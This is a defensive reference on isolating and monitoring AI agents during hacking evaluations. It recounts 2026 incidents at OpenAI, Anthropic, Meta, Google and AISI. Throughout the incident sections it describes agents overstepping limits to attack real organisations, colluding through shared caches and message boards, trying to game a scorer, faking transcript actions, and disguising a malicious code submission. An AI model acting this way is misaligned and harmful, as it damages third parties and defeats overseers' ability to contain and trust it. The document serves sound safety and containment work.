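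| Attempts without an escape | Highest escape rate still plausible | Expected escapes at that rate in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

Even 300,000 clean attempts are not very reassuring, because they are still consistent with an average of one escape per 100,000 runs, which would mean a 63% chance of at least one escape in that many runs. A team would need about 5.8 million clean attempts to show with 95% confidence that this chance is below 5%.

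A small test can easily miss a problem as rare as Anthropic's incidents, which affected six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If problems occurred at random at that rate, a check of 300 runs would find none about 99% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, which is false if agents can share what they find. Suppose each run has one chance in 100,000 of discovering a way out. Over 100,000 isolated runs, the expected number of escapes is one. If the runs happen one after another, and the first agent to get out leaves instructions that every later agent finds and follows, the expected number is about 37,000.

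A shared setup can also make the attempts' outcomes correlated, even without communication. Four of Anthropic's six runs were attempts at the same challenge, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that all the cases the company eventually found came from evaluations built by one partner. Suppose a team makes its 300 attempts in ten batches of 30, with each batch sharing a configuration that largely determines whether escape is possible. The team then has closer to ten independent observations than 300, and ten batches without an escape rule out only a failure rate above 26% per batch.

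Marchand and colleagues found that success rates generally rose as models used more tokens, and they warn that finding no escapes at one token limit doesn't rule out a weakness. An hour-long test is therefore poor evidence about an agent that will work for a week, so longer runs need their own tests.

Using several independent barriers can lower the risk of escape further than testing a single barrier can. If an agent gets past each of two barriers 1% of the time, and getting past one doesn't change its chance of getting past the other, it gets past both in 0.01% of runs. Two network controls with the same software flaw aren't independent, because an attack that defeats one will probably defeat the other.

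### Choosing isolation from test results

In a July 2026 case at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), virtual machines contained the agents, but network isolation was missing. According to the *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times in virtual machines that were deliberately given internet access. No agent broke out of its virtual machine, but in ten runs an agent took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations online. AISI had already published a protocol that rates isolation separately for the tools a model can use, the protection of the host, and the network. An operator should choose a level for each.

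The strictness of the isolation should depend most on the model's measured skill at exploiting software. The operator should use the model's best result from tests in which its refusals have been removed and it has at least as much time to work as in the planned job.

Behaviour evaluations estimate the model's tendency to leave its assigned scope. A bad result should lead to stronger isolation, but a good result should not justify weakening it, because models can behave differently under test. AISI concludes that containment should not depend on a model's voluntary compliance with its limits.

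OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure during a hacking evaluation could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of a finished product. Even a drop from 5% to 0.05% would leave 50 such cases in 100,000 runs. Capability tests usually switch such safeguards off, so they need stronger isolation than ordinary use of the same model.

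The last fact is what an escaped agent could reach, such as weights, keys, customers' data or another organisation's systems. This is often the easiest of the four to change, since moving a sandbox away from valuable machines may take less work than strengthening it.

The tiers below are this reference's synthesis, not a published standard. The tier to use is the highest one with any condition that applies.

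| Tier | Conditions | Isolation | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model fails simple exploitation tests, has stayed within scope and has its safeguards on, with nothing valuable nearby | gVisor | Approved sites, through an outside proxy |
| 2 | The model can exploit known flaws, reads untrusted content, or shares machines with other people's data | A new microVM for each run | Model API and a read-only package copy |
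| 3 | The model can find unknown flaws, has left its scope in tests, or has its safeguards off | A new microVM for each run, on machines reserved for this work | Model API only, behind two independent network barriers |
| 4 | The model can find unknown flaws in hardened systems and has its safeguards off, or an escape could reach critical systems or weights | MicroVMs on air-gapped machines | None to the outside |

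A small model that tidies spreadsheets could run in tier 1, but would move to tier 2 if it also read customers' email. OpenAI's Astra, which found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system, would belong in tier 3 with its safeguards on and in tier 4 during hacking tests with them off.

Tier 4 is stricter than what OpenAI and Anthropic describe for their own tests. Both have moved high-risk work to stronger sandboxes, but neither has said it requires an air gap for such tests. The argument for an air gap is that a hypervisor is also a hardened system, so a model that can break into other hardened systems may be able to break into the hypervisor too. A developer that cannot run the model behind an air gap could use tier 3 with fewer, shorter runs and a person watching each one, but this would be riskier.

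Software should enforce the chosen isolation level. METR's platform will not start a strict run if any required control is unavailable, so nobody can unknowingly use a weaker sandbox. Individual tasks can raise the level set for a group of tests but cannot lower it. METR warns that isolation "bounds where the agent can go, not what it does". For example, an agent with permission to send email can send a harmful message at any isolation level.

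### Does strict isolation make agents less useful?

Some complaints about slow sandboxes are justified. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and microVMs can be excessive for a script that runs for 50 milliseconds. A microVM that takes 2.4 seconds to start would take almost 50 times as long to start as the script takes to run. The paper also argues that gVisor causes problems for some build tools.

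The solution is to start one microVM per task and keep it until the task ends. Huang and colleagues found that half of DeepSeek's microVMs lasted longer than 15.5 minutes. Firecracker takes 1.8 seconds longer to start than Docker, which is only 0.2% of that time. Snapshots can shorten the wait.

Much of the remaining slowdown is also small compared with the time the model takes to respond. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare company's agents, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds when opening a connection and made sequential file reading 20% to 40% slower. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer, so users would hardly notice. The effect is greater for an agent that compiles large programs. On METR's most restrictive network setting, a loop that started programs one after another ran about 35 a second, compared with 410 on the open setting. Most of that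 difference comes from recording each program before it starts, and an operator might reasonably skip this step for low-risk work.

Compatibility may be harder to solve than speed. *SideKernel* (2026) compared five microVM sandboxes for coding agents in 23 usability tests. The best two, including the paper's own system, passed 19 tests, and the other three passed 12. Developers may switch off a sandbox that keeps breaking their tools, so an organisation should test its usual work in a sandbox before making it compulsory.

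### Does it make tests unrealistic?

A more serious objection is that offline tests are unrealistic. A real attacker has internet access, so a model tested offline may appear less capable than it would be if stolen, and its developer may then protect the weights too lightly. AISI allowed internet access for this reason. Since its incident, it has required testers to justify that access each time.

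Most tests don't need the live internet to be realistic. Testers can put manuals, software packages, saved web pages and imitation targets inside the sandbox. They can then run a smaller set of tests with access to a few approved sites and compare the scores. If internet access makes little difference, the offline score is good enough. If it makes a large difference, the developer should use the higher score to decide how well to protect the weights. For tests that do need the internet, Anthropic first wants to establish whether testers can reliably detect and stop a model that acts outside its scope.

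Isolation can also encourage the behaviour it is meant to contain. If the sandbox blocks a file that a task needs, a persistent agent may start looking for a way out. The evaluation that led to the Hugging Face incident had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their improvised messages. Testers should therefore confirm that each task can be solved from inside the sandbox with the network rules on.

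They should also be careful about how they describe the sandbox to the model. Anthropic had wrongly told its models that they had no internet access, and the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. It now recommends an instruction such as "You should not access the internet", which remains correct even if someone has left a connection open.

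## How models left their test environments in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) confirmed that models had taken unauthorised action against real organisations or people during hacking tests. In OpenAI's most serious case, agents broke out of an environment with no direct internet connection, while in the other cases the environment was already online, by mistake or on purpose. A careful check of the configuration could have prevented most of these incidents, but probably not the OpenAI breakout.

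### How OpenAI's package mirror became a way out

OpenAI gave each run its own container. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent could use a shell, Python, a browser and a package installer, but packages came from Artifactory, a mirror made by JFrog. Some jobs could also read web pages through a cache OpenAI controlled. For hacking tests, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

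The problems began during training, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from Google Drive files it could not open. It tried to make the mirror fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file on the mirror. Four days later, an agent with a similar problem left a note there asking whether anyone could upload the file it needed. Agents in other runs found such notes the next day and added their own. They could do this without exploiting anything because their runs shared a login.

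By 26 May, agents had used information from the notes to reach the internet through a flaw that let them choose which outside addresses the mirror contacted. A month later, agents exploited a second flaw, in how the mirror renewed logins, to gain administrator access to it.

OpenAI saw some of this activity but did not take the mirror offline until 5 July, after heavy use had crashed it. The company then removed the shared login from new jobs, blocked the vulnerable functions and brought a rebuilt mirror online early on 6 July. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours after the rebuilt mirror came online.

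The message board also reappeared, this time in the names of folders in the mirror's cache. *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model*, a post by the mirror's maker (JFrog, 2026), warns that agents can turn even a leftover upload credential into a shared memory. But outside reviewers found that agents could create these folders with only the permissions needed to install packages. A cache shared by many runs can therefore carry messages even if nobody has permission to upload files.

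### From the mirror to Hugging Face

On 9 July, an agent gained administrator rights on the virtual machine hosting its container and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, so the agent went through the mirror instead. Agents also took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone, which gave them a base outside OpenAI. The next day, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' access keys in a public dataset and posted them to the message board.

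The attack reached Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Hugging Face's servers automatically open uploaded datasets to show visitors a preview. Agents uploaded datasets that made a server reveal its credentials, and later that day they made servers run commands.

By 13 July, agents had run code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They had full control of at least one production machine and administrator-level access to a connected cluster. They had also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They went from a single worker to high-level access in several clusters in less than 13 hours. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

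Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The barriers that failed

Several barriers failed on the way, and most of them need a different remedy.

| Barrier | Why it failed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No direct internet connection | The mirror had a connection, and agents could control where it went | A fixed set of packages on a server with no outside connection |
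| A separate container for each run | Runs shared a login and could see the same cache | Separate credentials, and no cache that one run can change and another can read |
| The mirror's login system | It accepted a forged administrator token | The fixed version, on a network designed as if an attacker already controlled the mirror |
| The mirror's package handling | It processed untrusted package data before checking it, so agents could run code and steal its signing key | The fixed version, with signing keys kept on another machine |
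| The virtual machine around the container | Agents gained administrator rights on it | A microVM, with the network rules enforced outside it |
| Outbound network controls | They blocked the agents' direct connections but trusted the mirror's | A second, independent set of controls that also covers supporting services |
| Hugging Face users' access keys | Users had exposed them in public files | Regular scans for exposed keys, and automatic cancellation |
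| Hugging Face's dataset workers | They opened strangers' files with valuable credentials within reach | A sandbox without credentials for each upload |

OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from these research environments. It also found that an agent had used another flaw in the mirror, CVE-2026-66384, to replace a trusted container image in the cache with its own. Any test that loaded the image would have run the agent's code, though OpenAI found no evidence that any test did.

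Other companies that host their own Artifactory need version 7.161 or later. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a dated list of these incidents on his blog, counted eight CVEs credited to OpenAI staff in the release notes for 7.161.15.

JFrog concludes that repair speed is now the leading factor in security, and says OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. Fast repairs help other Artifactory users, but they would not have been enough for OpenAI, because agents had been getting out through the mirror since May and found new flaws within days of the July repair. Removing the route was safer, and OpenAI eventually did so.

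### Why hundreds of agents joined in

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned tasks. They joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and were generally inclined to help other agents.

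Most of the models had tasks that they could not solve. In the test, ExploitGym, a model must break into a program by using one specified flaw, but some of those flaws cannot be used that way. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks may be impossible, so OpenAI had reason to expect trouble.

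Accounts of the motive differ. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find the solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to calculate the correct answers without breaking into anything, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way.

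OpenAI had not switched on any such check. The agents could have submitted the calculated answers and received full marks, so they didn't need to attack Hugging Face even to cheat. The test could also have recorded cheating as hacking ability, which is a serious fault in a score used to help decide how much security a model needs.

The review has limits. OpenAI set its scope and could redact non-public information, although the reviewers say OpenAI removed nothing important without telling readers. They couldn't run the main model themselves. They also had too many transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had faked, apparently as small tests.

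### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs. In six of them, which made up three separate incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. All six runs were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

The exercises ran in an environment built by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic's prompt described an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines online. The models therefore didn't have to break out of a sandbox, and they got into their targets with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

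Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that the targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** carried on. In four runs, it couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. In every run it eventually recognised that the company was real, and in two it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
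- **Claude Mythos 5** talked itself out of the evidence. It uploaded a malicious package to the Python index PyPI, where the package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get further into that company. Early in the run, it had written that such an upload would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then decided that it was in a simulation.
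- **An internal research model** stopped, but only after scanning about 9,000 targets and breaking into one company's application. It ended the attack when it realised that the system had nothing to do with the exercise.

Those six runs amount to a rate of about 4 in 100,000, so a million runs would produce about 43 like them. With so few events, the plausible range is roughly 16 to 93, and the four linked attacks on one company make the estimate even less certain. The rate also depends on how many environments had an open connection, so it does not measure how often a model would attack a real system if it had the chance.

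### A fourth incident and a changed diagnosis

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The July review had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, including this one. The total is now seven runs, but the seventh can't be added to the rate of six in 141,006 because it came from outside that sample. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

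Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, partly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. Its new assessment identifies two faults in the models, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

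Some of the evidence comes from restarting models partway through the recorded runs with altered information. When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown individual results without the preceding history, were much more likely to recognise that a system was real.

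The same method made the internal research model look worse. It continued its attack in most replays, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. That weakens Anthropic's cautious suggestion in July that more advanced models were responding more appropriately. Opus 4.7's result was more encouraging, because the model attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

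Anthropic then built a simulated exercise that could not be solved within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models always wrote first that the environment was simulated. This time they were right, so how often they would do the same to a real company is unknown. Still, 30% is far too high for a tester to rely on the model to avoid harmful actions.

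### The UK institute's tests with internet access

AISI, unlike Anthropic, knew that its agents were online. It tested seven models in 122 runs and counted 19 unauthorised actions, which occurred in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

The overall rate, about 8%, is nearly 2,000 times the rate in Anthropic's July review. AISI counted a wider range of behaviour, including failed attempts, but the open connection probably explains much of the gap, because most of Anthropic's hacking tests run offline.

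In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to vouch for the code and pressed a maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases.

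AISI's runs were not fully separate either. One agent left public messages on GitHub inviting others to collaborate, and later agents found and reused what it had left. CyberScoop reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had reused another agent's GitHub tokens. The agents ran in virtual machines but could still share material through GitHub, as agents in OpenAI's runs had through its package mirror.

Faulty prompts were part of the cause, because in some runs they made the task look impossible unless the agent went outside its scope. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told them to avoid social engineering or to limit their use of the internet.

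Willison was surprised that AISI had not used a network sandbox, and found the attacks entirely unsurprising given that AISI had also switched off the developers' classifiers. AISI says both choices were common practice, but accepts that it should have reconsidered internet access sooner as models improved.

### One vendor, four developers

Irregular's tests also led to incidents at other companies. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reported that a Meta model hacked another company after an error by Meta's testing partner gave it internet access. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the partner as Irregular and the model as Muse Spark 1.1, and reported that the model changed the hacked company's internal systems.

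Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case on 29 July. A fictional target had the same name as a real domain, and the model attacked the real website. Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies during an Irregular test in May. As Willison notes, Google had known since July but had not considered the break-ins worth disclosing, because the model did no harm and stopped once it determined that each company was real.

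| Case | Internet connection | Who ran the environment | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Closed, until agents exploited unknown flaws | OpenAI | Joined an attack they recognised as out of scope |
| Anthropic, four incidents | Open by mistake | Irregular | Mostly continued, but one stopped |
| OpenAI's second case | Open by mistake | Irregular | Mistook a real website for the target |
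| Meta | Open by mistake | Irregular | Exploited a flaw and changed internal systems |
| Google, three break-ins | Open | Irregular | Stopped after getting in |
| AISI | Open on purpose | AISI | Targeted real people and projects |

A shared vendor can repeat one mistake across the industry. The earliest known case at Irregular dates from January, but Anthropic did not notify Irregular of its findings until 27 July. If either company had read the January transcripts at the time, one warning could have protected all four developers. Using several vendors would reduce this risk but give each developer more environments to check.

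These problems also occur outside hacking tests. Willison's list includes OpenAI agents that exchanged thousands of messages through public wikis while working on web research tasks. He also quotes a *New York Times* report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's website.

### Faulty set-up or misaligned models?

Anthropic was right in July that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended, and it reaffirmed this in its September assessment. But it no longer treats the open connection as enough to explain what the models did once they were online.

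OpenAI calls the behaviour in its own case misaligned and attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, a very persistent model and messages from other agents. The findings of Wijk and colleagues support the description "misaligned", since the agents recognised that they were out of scope. The claim that the combination is rare is more doubtful, because all three elements had been present in OpenAI's training runs since May, and AISI's agents also left messages for one another. The reviewers did not investigate whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how it arose in training.

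Anthropic has some evidence that training can produce such behaviour. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In later simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. Anthropic's released models behaved less badly in the same simulations. A review that began in April had flagged more than 10% of the environments in Anthropic's training mix for problems such as cheating and broken tasks.

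Cheating in training may not fully explain the behaviour. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, which did not become more common during the training runs the company examined. Developers therefore can't assume that fixing their training tasks will remove the tendency, and they need secure environments in the meantime.

### Why better prompts don't replace isolation

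In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, running a model with a finished product's instructions and surrounding software could cut its attacks on outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Testers should take this easy precaution wherever it doesn't distort the result.

They would still have been a weak defence on their own. If a 100-fold reduction had applied equally to the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack, about seven would have remained. According to Wijk and colleagues, a single agent found the working Hugging Face keys and then the first way to extract data from the servers. Seven agents might have failed, because much of the attack depended on cooperation, but it would be unsafe to rely on that.

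OpenAI also measured the reduction on a kind of misbehaviour it already knew about. Anthropic says nothing in its pre-release tests indicated misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's, because it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. A prompt that works in familiar situations may fail in an unfamiliar one, whereas a network barrier doesn't depend on how the model interprets its instructions.

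### A checklist before a dangerous-capability test

This checklist combines precautions drawn from the other incidents with the practices Anthropic now asks outside testers to follow. Testers should go through it before every new test and whenever the environment changes.

1. **Justify each connection.** Write down why the test needs it. If the test can run offline, run it offline.
2. **Trace the indirect routes.** List everything the sandbox can reach, directly or through other services, and remove whatever the test doesn't need.
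3. **Try to get out.** From inside the finished sandbox, try to contact an outside machine that the testers control, by every route on the list. Check that machine's logs for anything that arrives. A setting in a file does not prove that a connection is closed.
4. **Check the vendor's environment too.** Repeat the previous step there, and agree in writing who is responsible for keeping it offline.
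5. **Check that runs are separate.** Leave a harmless marker in one run and look for it from another, including in folder names and cached downloads.
6. **Let the model look for weaknesses.** Have it study the configuration and then try to escape, under supervision and offline. Tell it to stop and report if it succeeds.
7. **Solve every task by the intended route.** Do this in the finished sandbox, and remove any task that nobody can solve.
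8. **Look up the fictional names.** Search for every company, domain and software package in the exercise, and replace any that exist. Domains ending in ".test" are safe because no real website can use that ending. For a package name that doesn't exist yet, make sure the model can't register it.
9. **Write the scope as instructions.** Name the permitted targets, actions and network limits. Tell the model to stop and report if a target seems real or the task seems impossible.
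10. **Provide a working way to stop.** Test it before the run, since the January incident followed a failed attempt to abort.
11. **Keep the other safeguards on.** Switch off only those that would distort the measurement, and record who approved it.
12. **Start small.** Run a short batch and read the transcripts before adding more agents or time. Anthropic's incidents took between 10 and 34 hours of active work per run, so a short trial may miss the behaviour, and longer runs need a trial of their own.
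13. **Put someone in charge of stopping the test.** That person needs live monitoring, the authority to end every run at once, and a way to contact outside organisations quickly.
14. **After a failure, start again from the second step.** Fixing the known flaw is not enough, because the model may find another on the same route.

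## Detecting an intrusion and stopping it

A person with the authority to end a test can use that authority only if they learn about the right events in time. OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July 2026. The June alert came two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, and the staff who handled it let the test continue. Operators therefore need both good logs and firm rules about what staff must do after an alert.

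### What to record at each layer

OpenAI is setting up common baseline monitoring of identity, networking and cluster control across its research systems. It is also adding sensors on individual machines and automated monitors that read agents' written reasoning. A developer with valuable weights should also log who reads them.

| Layer | What to record | What should alert someone at once |
|---|---|---|
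| Identity | Logins, new accounts, new tokens and changes of rights | An administrator account nobody requested, a token used from an unfamiliar place, or any use of a decoy credential |
| Network | Source, destination and volume of every connection, including refused ones | A port scan from a test job, or an offline job that tries to reach the internet |
| Host | Programs started and rights gained | A sandboxed process with administrator rights, or a sensor that stops reporting |
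| Cluster control | Containers created, disks attached and network routes opened | A privileged container that no scheduled job explains |
| Model access | Which account read which checkpoint, and how much of it | A large read that matches no scheduled job |
| Agent transcripts | Prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results | Attempts to get around a block, or messages to other runs |

Each record should include the identifier of the run that caused it. OpenAI's runs shared a login to the package mirror, so the login alone could not show which agent had done what.

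An alarm on reads of model weights needs a carefully chosen threshold, because an inference server normally reads a whole model when it starts. A thief can also stay under the threshold by copying slowly. Copying a 1 TB model over 30 days takes about 33 GB a day, which would not trigger an alarm set at 100 GB a day, so the operator should also track each account's total over a month.

For outbound traffic, checking whether a job has any reason to contact a site is more useful than checking the site's reputation. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* points out that the agents in the intrusion sent commands through pastebins, public datasets and other reputable services.

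Intruders may also attack the monitoring itself. On 19 July, agents inside OpenAI's systems read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's sensors. Machines should send their logs immediately to a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.

Investigators need to check transcripts against the other layers. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read, but Wijk and colleagues found faked actions. A host or network log can show whether a command in a transcript really ran.

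### 27 June: an alert explained away

The security tool reported a port scan inside the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package mirror to exchange messages and to get into the network. On-call staff advised that the run could continue. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but a port scan from a hacking test is easy to mistake for normal test activity.

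There had already been other warning signs. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and had also found cases of forbidden internet access. On the evening before the alert, agents had gained administrator rights on the mirror and created two administrator accounts within 22 minutes. Nothing in OpenAI's description of the incident suggests that the responders knew about those accounts.

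An alarm for unrequested administrator accounts would have gone off that evening, before the port scan. A rule to pause any run that uses a service to reach other machines would have stopped this run on 27 June. An alert is not a false alarm just because it was traced to a test.

### 5 July: a repair without a diagnosis

The next alert came after the mirror crashed. Responders found an unauthorised account, unknown repositories, plug-ins that could run commands, and altered settings. They took the mirror offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI reported the flaw to the mirror's maker, JFrog, the next day.

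This was a sound response to a compromised server. But the incident response leaders did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered, although the responders on 27 June had identified it. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed hacking tests on 7 July without dealing with the agents' cooperation.

In this case, a rule about when to restart testing would have helped more than a faster alarm. After an administrator-level compromise, hacking tests should stay paused until someone outside the test team approves a written account of which runs were involved, what they were trying to do, and which earlier alerts they caused.

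OpenAI's account describes no further alert until 19 July, so the whole attack on Hugging Face took place between alerts. On 9 July, the network controls refused a direct connection from a virtual machine that an agent had taken over. An alarm for refused connections could have drawn attention to that agent two days before the break-in.

### 19 July: five and a half hours

The third alert concerned unusual identity requests from accounts associated with the mirror. Like the other two, it came at a weekend.

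| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The security tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read the 956 secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain administrator rights on the machine beneath their container |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test |

At this point, nobody at OpenAI had connected the alert with Hugging Face, which had announced its breach on 16 July. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach affected OpenAI's data.

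The connection emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that responders had found among the agents' files. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because of the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the address of OpenAI's mirror and an outside account the agents had used. If the companies had exchanged such details on 17 July, they might have made the connection sooner.

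### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a reasoning monitor finding concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for crossing a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI is also building tools to shut down tests by type of workload, agent or evaluation, so responders don't have to find individual runs. Another planned tool would end a test automatically if nobody answers a page.

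If these rules had applied on 19 July, and notification and assessment had each taken the full 30 minutes, the pause would have come at 13:03, before agents read the secrets at 14:43. OpenAI wrote the deadlines for its reasoning monitors, but that day's alert came from a conventional security tool. Operators should apply the same deadlines to alerts from both.

The pause rule would also have changed the outcome on 27 June. The responders had confirmed that the agents were misusing the mirror, so they could not have dismissed the alert as a false alarm.

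OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. If the breach is counted from 04:38 on 11 July, when a Hugging Face server first disclosed secrets, the page would have gone out at least five hours before an agent shared the working access keys that the group used in the attack.

The estimate is plausible for this incident. OpenAI found that the agents wrote openly about deceiving the grader, and Wijk and colleagues found that they showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. But OpenAI made the estimate in hindsight, when it knew what behaviour to look for, and did not give a false-alarm rate. A model that expects someone to read its reasoning may be harder to catch. Paging staff earlier would also have achieved little under the old practice, since they had already received a genuine alert on 27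 June and let the run continue.

### Keeping alarms manageable

A rule to pause unless an alert is shown to be false takes a lot of staff time if there are many false alarms. Suppose a monitor had watched the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review, caught the six that reached real systems, and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. Staff would have had 1,410 false alarms to check, which would have taken 705 hours at 30 minutes each.

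Requiring two signals before paging someone would reduce false alarms. If a second, independent signal also had a 1% false-alarm rate, only about 14 harmless runs would trigger both. But if each signal caught 90% of real cases, requiring both would catch only 81%.

Operators should require a second signal before paging someone about an ambiguous event, such as an unusual amount of traffic. A test job that creates an administrator account or uses a decoy credential should trigger a page by itself. In hacking tests, a port scan of the assigned target may be normal, so the alarm should depend on whether the scan extends beyond that target.

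### Finding out months later

Anthropic learned about its incidents by searching old transcripts, rather than from its own alarms or a victim's complaint. Testers can't rely on an organisation to notice and complain when their model attacks it.

Live monitoring could have limited the harm, because the affected runs lasted many hours. An alert after the first unauthorised login, followed by a pause within an hour, would have prevented most of what came later.

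The search was still worthwhile, but it depended on Anthropic having kept the transcripts. A developer that deletes transcripts after six months would have lost the evidence of the January incident, which was discovered only in September. A developer also needs a list of every place where it or a vendor stores transcripts, because a search can otherwise miss some, as Anthropic's first search did.

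### How Hugging Face caught the attack

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real threats from routine noise in its security signals. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), combining several of these signals revealed the intrusion.

The company then lost time. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) says that the system connected the signals but rated them too low to page anyone, while noze says the signals were never properly connected during the attack. ZenML's version fits better with Hugging Face's disclosure, which also says that the system underestimated the severity.

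The delay was damaging because the agents moved quickly. They first ran a command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 on Saturday 11 July, and by 22:43 they had used a single stolen credential to get administrator access to several clusters. Their last recorded action was at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

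To contain the attack, the security team shut down the component that processed dataset settings. The team rebuilt the compromised clusters and replaced credentials even for clusters the agents had not directly accessed. It also gave each cluster its own credentials and blocked containers from reaching the cloud service that issues credentials.

Elastic, a maker of security software, notes that the attack used kinds of web exploitation that long predate generative AI. Existing detection rules are still useful, but they have to handle far more activity in far less time.

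### When commercial models refuse to help

The investigators wanted AI to help them reconstruct what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and malicious code.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours rather than the days Hugging Face would normally expect. The model also helped decode data the agents had disguised. An ordinary search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, so without decoding, investigators could have underestimated what the agents had taken.

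Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in those logs from going to another company. That would be a good reason to use a local model even if commercial models hadn't refused.

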